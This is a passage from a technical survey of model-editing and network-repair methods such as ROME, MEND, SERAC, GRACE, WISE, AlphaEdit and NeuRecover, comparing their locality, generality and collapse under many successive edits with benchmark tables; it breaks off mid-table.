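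For language models, a limit on the KL divergence takes a lot of computation to enforce. A question-answering model can give an unlimited number of answers, so De Cao and colleagues compared probabilities only for the most likely ones, on a sample of other inputs. KnowledgeEditor and MEND need such inputs only while their editing networks are being trained. ROME's KL term covers only one kind of prompt about the edited subject.

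The same penalty works less well when added directly to fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues tested this using the training data during each edit, which a model's owner may not have. In GPT-Neo, the penalty reduced the rise in perplexity from 0.195 to 0.026, but edit success fell from 0.55 to 0.40. In GPT-J, the rise in perplexity fell only from 0.125 to 0.109, while edit success fell from 0.80 to 0.36. MEND, which trains its editing network with this kind of penalty, did better on both measures in GPT-J. Its network can learn from many practice edits how to avoid side effects, while fine-tuning has to balance edit success against side effects from scratch for each edit.

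### Harm outside the control set

A control set that helps to compute an edit gives a biased measure of its side effects, just as a classifier's accuracy on its training images overstates its accuracy on new ones. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* by Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) therefore uses separate facts for computing edits and for testing them. They trained a small transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three different circular orders, with facts such as which entity is two steps clockwise from another. For each edit, they changed a fact about one circle, let the editing method use facts about a second circle to limit side effects, and tested for side effects on facts about the third.

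Edits with ROME distorted the model's internal vectors for unedited entities, and the model became worse at recalling and combining facts. The distortion was greater when the edit moved an entity further around its circle. Nishi and colleagues found similar distortions in Llama and Mamba models, for instance in the circular arrangement of the days of the week. They propose such distortions as an explanation for the wider damage from editing, though most of their evidence comes from the invented data.

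Even a separate control set can miss serious harm if its inputs rarely depend on what the edit changed. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its method, OVE, stops a model from reproducing passages of its training text. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. OVE selects a few neurons that promote a word in the passage and changes their output vectors to make that word less likely.

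Ideally, the change would lower one token's score and leave all the others alone. This is impossible in OLMo-7B, where an output vector has 4,096 entries but there are about 50,000 tokens, so OVE uses the best approximation:

Δv = δ(UUᵀ)⁻¹u.

Here u is the vector that converts the residual stream into a score for the chosen token, the columns of U are these vectors for all tokens, and δ is the requested change. The formula has the same structure as ROME's C⁻¹k\*, but with tokens in place of stored keys, so OVE protects the scores of other tokens, while ROME protects the layer's outputs for other inputs. OVE's formula does not protect other texts in which the same neuron correctly promotes the same token.

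Hakimi and colleagues tested for this kind of damage with same-target controls, which are texts from other sources where the unedited model correctly predicts the suppressed token as the next token. They compared OVE with REVS, an earlier method, on 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduces, and restored the original weights after each edit. The first column of results shows how many passages the model still reproduced in at least one of 21 attempts.

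| Method | Passages still reproduced | Same-target predictions broken | KL divergence on random text | Largest fall in accuracy on three other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, up to 5 updates | 24.5% | 19.3% | 0.0004 | 0.34 |
| OVE, up to 20 updates | 2.1% | 53.3% | 0.0023 | 0.55 |
| REVS | 32.0% | 4.1% | 0.0001 | 0.20 |

With up to 20 updates, OVE broke more than half of the same-target predictions, but the broad tests showed almost no damage. The way KL divergence is calculated explains how this can happen. Suppose an edit makes a token ten times less probable and spreads the lost probability over the others in proportion. The divergence is only about 0.0014 if the token's original probability was 0.001, as it might be in a random text, but about 1.04 if the token was the right answer with a probability of 0.6. That token is seldom the right answer in random texts, so averaging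 over them hides the larger divergence.

The same-target controls somewhat favour REVS, because they include every token that any compared method tried to suppress, and REVS targeted one token per passage while OVE could target several. These controls also cannot replace the broad tests. On Llama2-7B, REVS broke 12.4% of same-target predictions and OVE with up to five updates broke 4.3%, but the difference was much larger on the broad tests. The KL divergence on random text was 1.06 for REVS and 0.002 for OVE, and REVS lowered accuracy on the three other tasks by 4 to 9 points. Hakimi and colleagues had not tuned REVS for this model, which may explain part of the damage.

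OVE also shows why the number of changes is a poor measure of an edit's size. REVS made an average of 376 updates per passage in OLMo-7B, while OVE was limited to five. Yet after editing 100 passages in a row, OVE had moved the weights about four times as far from their original values as REVS had.

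## Correcting errors with added modules instead of changed weights

Another way to correct a network is to leave its weights unchanged and add a module that supplies the right output. Such a module needs a gate, which is a rule or small network that selects the inputs to correct. The output is unchanged for inputs the gate does not select, so generality and locality depend mostly on the gate.

### Lookup tables

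The simplest module is a table of inputs and corrected outputs, whose gate applies a correction only when the input exactly matches an entry. Its success and locality are perfect, but it has no generality. *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen et al., 2023) points out that even the slightest change to the input keeps the correction from being applied.

A looser gate can compare hidden states instead of words. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested a table that stores the average hidden state of each corrected question along with its answer. When a new question's state is close enough to a stored one, the table returns the stored answer. With ten edits to T5-large, a question-answering model with 770 million weights, the table gave the requested answer to 94.4% of reworded questions.

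The table answered only 51.5% correctly on a harder test, which included questions whose answers follow from an edit but differ from the stored answer. For example, one edit makes the USS Lawrence a Gearing-class destroyer, so the model should answer "false" when asked whether it was a Paulding-class destroyer. The table can only return "Gearing-class destroyer", which is wrong even if the gate opens correctly. The test also included questions that resemble an edited one but should keep their old answers, and the table changed 13.2% of those answers.

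### A patch network for predicted errors

Kauschke and Lehmann wanted to adapt classifiers to data that change after training. In one of their tests, a network trained on normal handwritten digits starts to receive flipped ones. In another, a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 also has to recognise 5 to 9. Fine-tuning on the new data could make the network forget the old, so they keep the original network and train two more:

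1. When a batch of labelled examples arrives, an error estimator learns to predict which inputs the original network misclassifies.
2. A patch network learns to classify such inputs. It reads the activations of one of the original network's inner layers, so it can reuse features that the network already computes.
3. For each new input, the patch network supplies the label if the estimator predicts an error. Otherwise the original network does.

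Both added networks continue to learn from later batches, so the number of modules stays the same.

This gate predicts whether the original network is wrong, without comparing the input to any particular correction. It is better suited to changes that affect a whole type of input, such as flipped digits, than to a single misclassified photograph, which would give the estimator only one error to learn from.

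### Patching one linear region

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) introduced REASSURE, a repair method that adds a patch to the network instead of changing its weights. Fu and Li object to changing weights because even changing a few, or a single layer, can alter the network's behaviour on other inputs, so a new repair can undo an earlier one. REASSURE's patch acts only on the linear region containing the faulty input, which is the set of inputs that switch on the same ReLU nodes.

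For example, the small network from the section on provable repair outputs −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) for x between 0 and 2. This equals −1 from x = 1 to x = 2. If the output in that region should be at least −0.2, the correction p is a constant 0.8. In general, p is a linear function plus a constant, and a linear program finds the p that meets the requirement while changing the output as little as possible.

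The gate is a small support network. For each boundary of the region, it computes

s(t) = ReLU(γt + 1) − ReLU(γt),

where t measures how far inside the boundary the input is (negative if it is outside) and γ sets the steepness. The result is 1 inside the boundary and falls to 0 at t = −1/γ. The support network combines these values into a single number g, which is 1 only if the input is inside every boundary. The patch then adds

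ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

to the output, where K is at least as large as p can get in either direction. If g is 1, this equals p, and if g is 0, it equals 0. With γ = 10 and K = 0.8, the patch adds 0.8 from x = 1 upwards, 0.4 at x = 0.95 and nothing below x = 0.9. The output changes steeply near the border but does not jump, as it could after provable repair, and the result is still an ordinary ReLU network.

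Fu and Li prove that REASSURE always finds a patch and that the patched network meets the requirement throughout the repaired region. If γ is large enough, outputs do not change in regions that do not touch the repaired one, and no neighbouring region goes from correct to incorrect, so later patches cannot undo earlier ones.

They compared REASSURE with provable repair on three tasks, and both methods made every requested correction. The table shows the networks' overall accuracy.

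| Repaired inputs | Before repair | REASSURE | Provable repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 handwritten digits | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| 87 regions of a collision-avoidance network | 97.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% |
| 50 difficult photographs | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

The comparison on digits may be unfair to provable repair, because Fu and Li applied it to the first hidden layer, and Sotoudeh and Thakur had found that repairing early layers tends to cause the most drawdown. On the collision-avoidance network, though, repairing the last layer did worse than repairing the first. For the photographs, Fu and Li started REASSURE's patches from an inner layer to save computation, which gives up the guarantee that the patches affect only similar images.

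REASSURE's gain on digits also shows how little it generalises. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0% after 100 digits were repaired. Those digits came from the test set of 10,000 images, so correcting only them would account for the whole gain. The same is true of the gains of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 points from repairing 10, 20 and 50 digits. A large network has so many linear regions that another image of the same digit usually lies in a different one.

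### Patches for a neighbourhood

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces PatchPro to defend classifiers against adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an image that cause a wrong label. PatchPro uses a neighbourhood of chosen size around a given image instead of a linear region. If no pixel differs by more than r from that image, the gate opens and a small patch network adds its output to the original network's. Training continues until a verifier proves that every image in the neighbourhood gets the right label, or until it reaches a limit on attempts.

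In a test with 100 attacked digits and r = 0.1, PatchPro, REASSURE and provable repair all corrected every digit. Drawdown was 62.4% for provable repair and zero for the two patch methods. PatchPro took 37 seconds and REASSURE 738. With 1,000 digits, PatchPro finished in under 13 minutes, while REASSURE ran out of time or memory.

For images outside all the neighbourhoods, PatchPro applies every patch made for the class that the original network predicts. This can make a correct prediction harder to attack. But if an attack has already changed the prediction, PatchPro applies patches for the wrong class. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate method to detect such images. On large networks, they train the patches on a sampled approximation of an inner layer's activations, so the proof no longer holds.

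### SERAC: a scope classifier and a second model

SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues propose in place of the hidden-state table, is the closest language-model counterpart to neural network patching. Like patching, it uses a classifier to divert some inputs to a second network, but the classifier identifies a relevant edit instead of predicting an error. SERAC stores each edit as text. For a new question, the scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second, smaller model answers the question with that edit as additional input. Otherwise the original model answers.

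The second model takes the edit as input, so it can answer "false" to the question about the Paulding-class destroyer. On the harder test, SERAC correctly answered 91.3% of the questions that an edit should affect, compared with 51.5% for the table.

Most of the remaining errors came from the scope classifier. On the difficult questions that an edit should affect, the second model was 98.7% accurate when given the edit, but the classifier recognised only 85.5% of these questions. In a fact-checking test, it correctly rejected only 70.6% of the claims that were closely related to an edit but outside its scope. By default, the classifier turns each text into a vector separately and compares the vectors, which may barely differ for "105,000 coronavirus deaths" and "111,000 coronavirus deaths". A classifier that reads both texts together reduced the share of wrongly changed answers in this test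 from 24.7% to 7.4%, but it takes more computation because it has to process the input with every stored edit.

Mitchell and colleagues also tried putting the selected edit in the original model's prompt. With the same scope classifier, the model then answered only 48.7% of ordinary rewordings correctly, compared with 98.6% for SERAC. Newer models use information in their prompts much better, as the retrieval baseline of Ren and colleagues showed in 2026. The second model may no longer be necessary, but a search system still has to find the right fact.

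### Transformer-Patcher: one neuron per mistake

Transformer-Patcher resembles REASSURE in that it adds ReLU-like units and keeps all the original weights. For each wrong token, it adds one neuron to the model's last MLP layer. If q is the vector entering the layer, the output becomes

MLP(q) + σ(q · k + b)v,

where σ is the activation function. The vector k and the number b form the gate, and v is the correction. With ReLU, the neuron is on if q · k + b is positive.

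REASSURE's support network encloses a region on all sides, but a single neuron can only divide the space in two, so it activates for every vector on one side, however far that vector is from the mistake. Huang and colleagues therefore store 40,000 vectors from other inputs and penalise the neuron during training if it activates for them.

They tested the penalty on a question-answering model with 139 million weights, making about 140 successive edits in each run. With the penalty, the model answered 82% of rewordings correctly and kept 99.7% of its original accuracy on a sample of its training questions. Without it, the model answered 94% of rewordings correctly but kept only 6.9% of that accuracy, because moving the boundary to include more rewordings had also included most of the unrelated questions.

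### GRACE: stored keys with a radius

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) presents GRACE, which uses distance as its gate, like PatchPro. GRACE compares hidden states instead of pixels, so two questions with different words can still be close. It stores entries, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the edited input's hidden state as it enters one chosen layer. If a new hidden state is within the radius of its nearest key, that key's value replaces the layer's output. In GPT models, GRACE makes this replacement only at the last token of the prompt. Gradient descent finds the value, and all the original weights stay fixed.

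GRACE adjusts the radii as edits accumulate. If a new edit falls near an existing key and requires the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius. If it requires a different answer, GRACE adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to a T5 model with 60 million weights. Afterwards, its answers to the edited questions had an F1 score of 0.96, which here measures word overlap with the right answers. On other questions from its original task, the score fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. In further tests, a larger initial radius improved answers to unseen rewordings but interfered more with unrelated questions. Edits in the model's last block hardly generalised, probably because rewordings were further apart there.

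### WISE: a second copy of one weight matrix

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, copy the second weight matrix of one MLP layer and edit only the copy. Provable repair also keeps two versions of a layer's weights, but its repaired version contributes to the output for every input. WISE uses the edited copy W′ only if its output differs enough from that of the original matrix W:

‖a(W′ − W)‖ > ε,

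where a is the vector entering the matrix. The threshold ε is the smallest difference that any edited question produces. If three edited questions produce differences of 12, 15 and 30, then ε is 12. A rewording that produces 14 goes to the edited copy, and one that produces 11 goes to the original.

Training increases the difference for edited questions and reduces it for unrelated text. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, the proportion of unrelated questions to which the model still gave its original answers was 1.00. Without this part of the training, the proportion fell to 0.72, although the success rate on edited questions rose from 0.77 to 0.84.

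Since all edits share one copy, they can interfere with one another. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the edits into groups, train each group on a random subset of the copy's weights, and merge the results.

### Rewordings after 1,000 edits

The next table compares how three methods perform on rewordings after 1,000 zsRE edits. The figures for LLaMA-2-7B come from the WISE paper. The others come from *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method of the same name that builds on WISE. Both papers also tested DEFER, a method inspired by SERAC, but models edited with it answered at most 8% of the rewordings correctly.

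| Model | Method | Edited questions | Rewordings | Unrelated questions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| | WISE | 77% | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| | WISE | 45% | 44% | 51% |
| | REPAIR | 68% | 65% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRACE | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| | WISE | 44% | 41% | 72% |
| | REPAIR | 72% | 70% | 67% |

GRACE behaves almost like a lookup table in these tests. The WISE paper suggests that a token's hidden state in such models may be a poor measure of similarity in meaning, so a reworded question falls outside every radius. GRACE had changed no unrelated answers, so a larger radius might have helped even if it reduced locality somewhat.

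WISE did much worse in the REPAIR paper than in the WISE paper. According to the REPAIR paper, after many edits, the differences measured by WISE's gate overlap for edited, reworded and unrelated questions, so no threshold can separate them. REPAIR trains similar edits together, removes the copy with the most errors, and trains a new one on the failed edits. This improved all three scores on Llama-3-8B, but on Qwen2.5-7B it changed more unrelated answers than WISE did.

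These results need some caution, because Wang and colleagues tested WISE as a rival method and on different models. They also may not have rerun every method. Their GRACE scores on Llama-3-8B are identical to the WISE paper's for LLaMA-2-7B, and their DEFER scores after 30 edits of Llama-3-8B match the WISE paper's after only 10 edits of LLaMA-2-7B.

The WISE paper itself gives evidence that the gate becomes a problem at scale. One version keeps several edited copies and chooses the one whose output differs most from the original's. After 3,000 edits, its success, generality and locality scores averaged 0.73. They would have averaged 0.82 if the gate had always chosen correctly.

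### How the modules grow

| Method | What a correction adds | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | a patch network | 66 parameters per region, in a network of about 3,000 |
| SERAC | a stored text | about 3 kilobytes per edit, plus two fixed networks |
| Transformer-Patcher | one neuron per wrong token | 4.5% more weights after about 2,300 edits |
| GRACE | a key, a value and a radius, unless an existing key fits | 137 keys for 1,000 edits of T5 |
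| WISE | nothing, until the copy is full | 0.64% more weights |

Each REASSURE patch is small, but the patches for the 87 regions of the collision-avoidance network have about 5,700 parameters in total, nearly twice as many as the network itself. Provable repair doubles the number of parameters no matter how many corrections it makes. On the photographs, each REASSURE patch has about 500,000 parameters, even though it starts from an inner layer.

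GRACE saves space only when edits share an answer. When Hartvigsen and colleagues used it to replace false sentences in generated biographies, nearly every correction was unique, and 1,392 edits needed 1,341 keys. With about 4,500 keys, the T5 model took 1.32 times as long to answer as the unedited model. Because the entries are separate, deleting a key undoes its edit.

WISE avoids this growth by putting many edits into the same weights, but its success rate on LLaMA-2-7B fell from 90% after 100 edits to 77% after 1,000.

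Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the original model to imitate the whole system, then emptying the memory. Huang and colleagues recommend using added neurons for immediate corrections, then fine-tuning the model on the accumulated mistakes and removing the neurons. Both proposals keep the modules small but bring back the risk of forgetting that comes with changing the weights.

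## What happens when edits accumulate

A network in use keeps producing new errors, so its owner has to correct a network that already contains corrections. A new correction can undo an old one, and side effects that are negligible for one correction can add up over hundreds.

### Twenty repairs in a row

Sohn and colleagues tested this with the first version of Arachne. They fully trained a CIFAR-10 classifier, split the test images into two halves and randomly picked 20 misclassified images from one half. Arachne tried to correct these misclassifications one at a time, each time starting from the model produced by the last successful repair. They used the other half, 5,000 images, only to measure accuracy.

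Arachne corrected 15 of the 20 images, and none of these repairs caused an error on the 200 control images. But accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to 98.9%, and accuracy on the 5,000 unseen images fell from 72.3% to 70%. On the unseen images, that is about 115 fewer correct classifications, or seven to eight for each image repaired.

The repairs varied a lot in their effects. The tenth, for a horse classified as a car, raised accuracy on the unseen images by 0.28 points. It corrected more than 30 of them, although the classifier became worse at recognising deer. The eighteenth, for a deer classified as a bird, lowered accuracy by 0.64 points and affected many unrelated classes. Sohn and colleagues conclude that accuracy declines gradually as repairs accumulate. However, 15 repairs are too few to rule out a later collapse. The control images came from the training set, so the search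 did not protect the images that Arachne had already repaired.

### NeuRecover and regression testing

Programmers guard against this problem with regression testing. They rerun the old tests after each change and usually add a test for every bug they fix, so they notice if a later change brings the bug back.

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, explain why regressions are a problem for neural networks too. In safety-critical applications, engineers examine each failure and decide whether it is acceptable, so every new failure adds work even if overall accuracy has improved. They criticise Arachne for looking only at misclassified images when it chooses weights, since correct classifications may depend on the same weights.

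Their method, NeuRecover, chooses weights using the training history. It compares the final network with a copy saved one epoch earlier, an epoch being one pass through the training data. On images kept out of training, it finds those that the last epoch changed from right to wrong (regressed) and those that it changed from wrong to right (improved). It then selects the weights

(B_reg ∩ F_reg) ∩ W_diff \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp).

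B_reg contains the weights with the largest gradients on the regressed images, and F_reg contains those with the largest forward impacts on them. B_imp and F_imp are the corresponding sets for the improved images, and W_diff contains the weights that changed most during the epoch. The symbol ∩ keeps only weights that are in both sets, and \ removes the weights in the set that follows. NeuRecover therefore selects weights that changed a lot and matter for the regressed images, but leaves out those that matter for the improved ones.

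A particle swarm then searches for new values, as in Arachne, but its fitness function uses the proportions of corrected and preserved images instead of their numbers. NeuRecover also chooses control images that the network only just classifies correctly, because these are the most easily misclassified after a repair.

Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with Arachne on nine combinations of classifier and dataset, each after five and after ten epochs of training. They measured the break rate, the share of correctly classified images that a repair causes the network to misclassify. NeuRecover had a lower break rate than Arachne in 12 of the 18 settings. Its highest break rate was 9.2%, compared with 39.7% for Arachne.

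NeuRecover's low break rate owed more to its fitness function than to its use of the training history. On one classifier of clothing images, the rate was 1.5%. It rose to 5.3% when Tokui and colleagues stopped excluding the weights that mattered for improved images, and to 20.1% when they replaced its fitness function with Arachne's.

They also tried to correct one type of error, cats classified as dogs. The table shows the results for one CIFAR-10 classifier. "Retraining" here means training from the start with additional images, including misclassified ones.

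| Method | Targeted errors corrected | Break rate | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 4.6% | 0.5% | +0.3 |
| Arachne | 33.2% | 3.7% | −1.0 |
| Retraining | 17.3% | 4.9% | +1.2 |

Retraining improved accuracy the most but also caused the most regressions, where the network misclassified images it had previously classified correctly. Tokui and colleagues call this the "shuffling effect" of retraining, because many errors disappear while many others appear. NeuRecover avoided regressions partly because it corrected few errors, only about 16 of the roughly 340 it targeted.

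They tested only single repairs, but the break rate matters even more over a series of repairs. If every repair broke a random 0.5% of the images that were still correct, 20 repairs would break about 10% of them. At 3.7%, they would break about 53%, not counting images that a later repair corrects again.

### 125 edits at once

Most early tests of multiple edits to language models combined the edits into a single update. Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with ENN, their version of Editable Training, on a BART question-answering model with 139 million weights. They trained both methods for the specific number of simultaneous edits in each test.

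| Simultaneous edits | Edit success, ENN | Edit success, MEND | Drawdown, ENN (points) | Drawdown, MEND (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | <0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 94% | 97% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 35% | 89% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 75 | 16% | 78% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 125 | 11% | 67% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

(For 25 edits with MEND, the paper's text gives 96% instead of the 89% in its results table.)

ENN matched MEND for a single edit but did much worse with 25 or more. MEND calculates each change separately and adds them up, so the changes increasingly interfere with one another. Drawdown remained low for both methods, so the main problem was failed edits rather than damage to other answers.

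### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Simultaneous edits all start from the original weights, whereas sequential edits build on weights changed by earlier edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Akshat Gupta, Anurag Rao and Gopala Anumanchipalli, studied sequential edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For ROME, the researchers drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact edits, with no repeated subjects within a set, and applied the edits one by one. About every ten edits, they checked whether the model retained the earlier ones. They also tested it on four standard language tasks, such as classifying reviews as positive or negative.

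Models edited with ROME deteriorated in two phases. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the models gradually lost earlier edits, more and more neighbouring facts changed, and performance on the four tasks declined. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, the models suddenly lost most earlier edits and could no longer do the tasks, and new edits began to fail.

The researchers attribute the gradual phase to drift. Each edit moves one layer further from its original weights while the other layers stay the same, so the layers fit together less and less well. The sudden phase began with a single edit, which they call a disabling edit. Disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as ordinary edits did. They ruined the model just as badly when the researchers applied them first, so accumulation was not the cause. Long sequences were dangerous mainly because they were more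 likely to include a disabling edit.

MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, lasted longer. When the researchers used it to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, sudden forgetting began after about 1,400 edits, and before that the model forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME. The edit that triggered the collapse did no such damage when they applied it to the unedited model, so MEMIT's failure probably did result from accumulation. GPT-J largely kept its performance on the four tasks, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before sudden forgetting began.

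### How a single ROME edit can ruin a model

Two papers traced the disabling edits to the way ROME's official code uses keys: *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024). In ROME's derivation, the same key k\* appears throughout the formula for Λ, the column vector that determines the size of the change, so the denominator, k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, is always positive. The code, however, mixes two keys. One is k\*, the average over random prefixes, and the other is k, the key from the prompt without a prefix:

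Λ = (v\* − Wk) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k).

This makes little difference if the two keys are similar, but if they are very different, the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the change to the weights very large.

In the earlier example, C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25, and ROME adds (0.6, 2.4) to the weights to close a gap of 3. Now suppose the key without a prefix is (4, −0.99). The denominator is 0.25 × 4 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the code adds (75, 300) instead. The output for (4, −0.99) still rises by exactly 3, so the edit succeeds. But the output for the key (1, 0), which should barely change, rises by 75.

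The two keys differ most when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Without a prefix, this token is the first in the text, where language models produce very unusual internal vectors. Adding a prefix moves the token later, where its vector is ordinary. A subject of several tokens avoids this problem even at the start of the prompt, because ROME takes the key from the subject's last token.

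*KnowledgeDebugger* reproduced the effect in 2026 with three new edits to GPT-2 XL. The harmful one, which used the prompt "China is located on the continent of" and the answer "Antarctica", raised perplexity 50-fold. The denominator and the size of the weight change are both normally around 10, but for this edit they were outside their usual ranges by three orders of magnitude.

The other two edits left the model intact. "Sri Lanka" also came at the start of its prompt but has more than one token, and "Germany" is a single token but came in the middle of "The capital of Germany is". The China edit also became harmless with r-ROME, a corrected version of ROME from *Rebuilding ROME* that uses the same key throughout.

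*Rebuilding ROME* tested r-ROME and a second corrected version, p-ROME, on sequences of 5,000 CounterFact edits. Edits made with r-ROME generalised better than those made with the original code but succeeded slightly less often, and the models kept their performance on other tasks. Towards the end of the sequences, p-ROME preserved that performance even better.

The disabling edits were therefore mostly due to a flaw in the code, although Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli had attributed them to a fundamental limitation of ROME. The flaw doesn't explain the gradual forgetting or MEMIT's collapse after 1,400 edits. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* leaves for future work both collapse from successive edits and why first tokens have such unusual vectors.

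### AlphaEdit and the null space

MEMIT weighs the error on old keys against the error on new ones, so every group of edits disturbs the old keys a little. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead restrict the change to directions that the old keys do not use. If the columns of K₀ are the old keys, they look for a projection matrix P that makes

ΔPK₀ = 0

for any change Δ. The edited layer then returns (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so its outputs for the old keys stay exactly the same. The unused directions form the null space of K₀.

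To find them, Fang and colleagues collect 100,000 keys from Wikipedia and calculate the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the old keys use it. Few eigenvalues are exactly zero in practice, so P keeps the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 and removes all others. The change for a new group of edits is

Δ_AlphaEdit = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

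As in MEMIT, K₁ contains the new keys and R the gaps between the wanted and the current values. K_p contains the keys of all earlier edits. Including it discourages changes to those edits, much as a programmer keeps a test for every bug already fixed. The identity matrix I limits the size of the change. For comparison, Fang and colleagues give MEMIT's formula for successive edits as

Δ_MEMIT = RK₁ᵀ(K_pK_pᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

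Suppose all old keys are multiples of (1, 0), so the direction (0, 1) is unused. The first edit should raise one of the layer's outputs by 2 for the key (1, 1). P turns this key into (0, 1), and the formula adds (0, 1) to the corresponding row of weights. Outputs for the old keys don't change. The output for (1, 1) rises by only 1 because the formula limits the size of the change, though this limit matters less for longer keys. If the new key were a multiple of (1, 0), P would reduce it to zero and AlphaEdit could not make the edit.

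Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in groups of 100. Their paper includes these results:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635.2 |
| | ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 449.1 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437.4 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622.5 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 | 621.8 |
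| | ROME | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 | 589.4 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 546.3 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 618.5 |

AlphaEdit's advantage was largest on Llama3-8B. On GPT-J, MEMIT inserted almost as many facts as AlphaEdit but did more damage to neighbouring ones. Grouping the edits probably helped MEMIT last for 2,000 edits here, whereas it had collapsed after about 1,400 when it edited GPT-J one fact at a time.

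AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score on Llama3-8B fell from 89.5 to 67.9, despite the proof that the method leaves preserved knowledge unchanged. The proof applies only to the keys in K₀. An edit can still change the layer's output for a neighbouring subject if that subject's key points partly in a direction counted as unused by P.

### AlphaEdit after 2,000 edits

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) obtained nearly the same efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table shows the efficacy score over all edits made up to each point.

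| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

A score near 50 is no better than random guessing. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits, but GPT-J's recovery is hard to reconcile with this. Even if all of the second 5,000 edits succeeded, a score of 97.8 would require at least 95.7% of the first 5,000 to succeed as well, and only 48.3% of those had succeeded when measured earlier. Adding other facts should not restore forgotten ones, so a measurement error at 5,000 edits seems more likely. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real.

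The evidence of a limit is stronger for Llama3-8B, because it also declined on general tests. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with a sharp drop after about 5,000 edits. The scores of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL changed less on most tests but started lower.

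AlphaEdit also does not work on every model. It succeeded on Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy score of 99.8, and on two small Llama models. On Gemma2-2B, the efficacy score was only 45.3, and accuracy on edited zsRE questions fell from 10.9% before the edits to 0.4% after. Suresh and Hariharan point out that Gemma-2 rescales the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, while AlphaEdit assumes it is added unchanged. AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 too, but that result is less informative because Phi-3 hardly distinguished true answers from false ones in this test even before the edits.

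Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the published text quality either. After 2,000 edits, the models' text was incoherent, although the three main scores, which only compare the probabilities of answers, were excellent. Part of the problem was in the code that generates text for several prompts at once. Replacing that code improved the unedited models' text, but the edited models' text remained incoherent. They could not determine whether the editing or another error in the code was responsible.

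By comparison, the trained editors RLEdit and HiEdit still worked after 20,000 and 8,000 successive edits, respectively.

### Successive changes to programming functions

Programming libraries change often, so a model that writes code needs many updates. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) tested such updates by inventing changes to 140 Python functions. For example, they renamed one function and reversed the order of another's inputs. They edited three code models with about seven billion weights each, then ran the generated programs in a version of Python that included the changes. A problem counted as solved if at least one of five programs passed its tests.

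The table shows the share of problems solved, as a range across the three models. The unedited models scored 1.00 on both sets of problems.

| Method | Changed functions, one edit | Changed functions, successive edits | Unchanged functions, successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|
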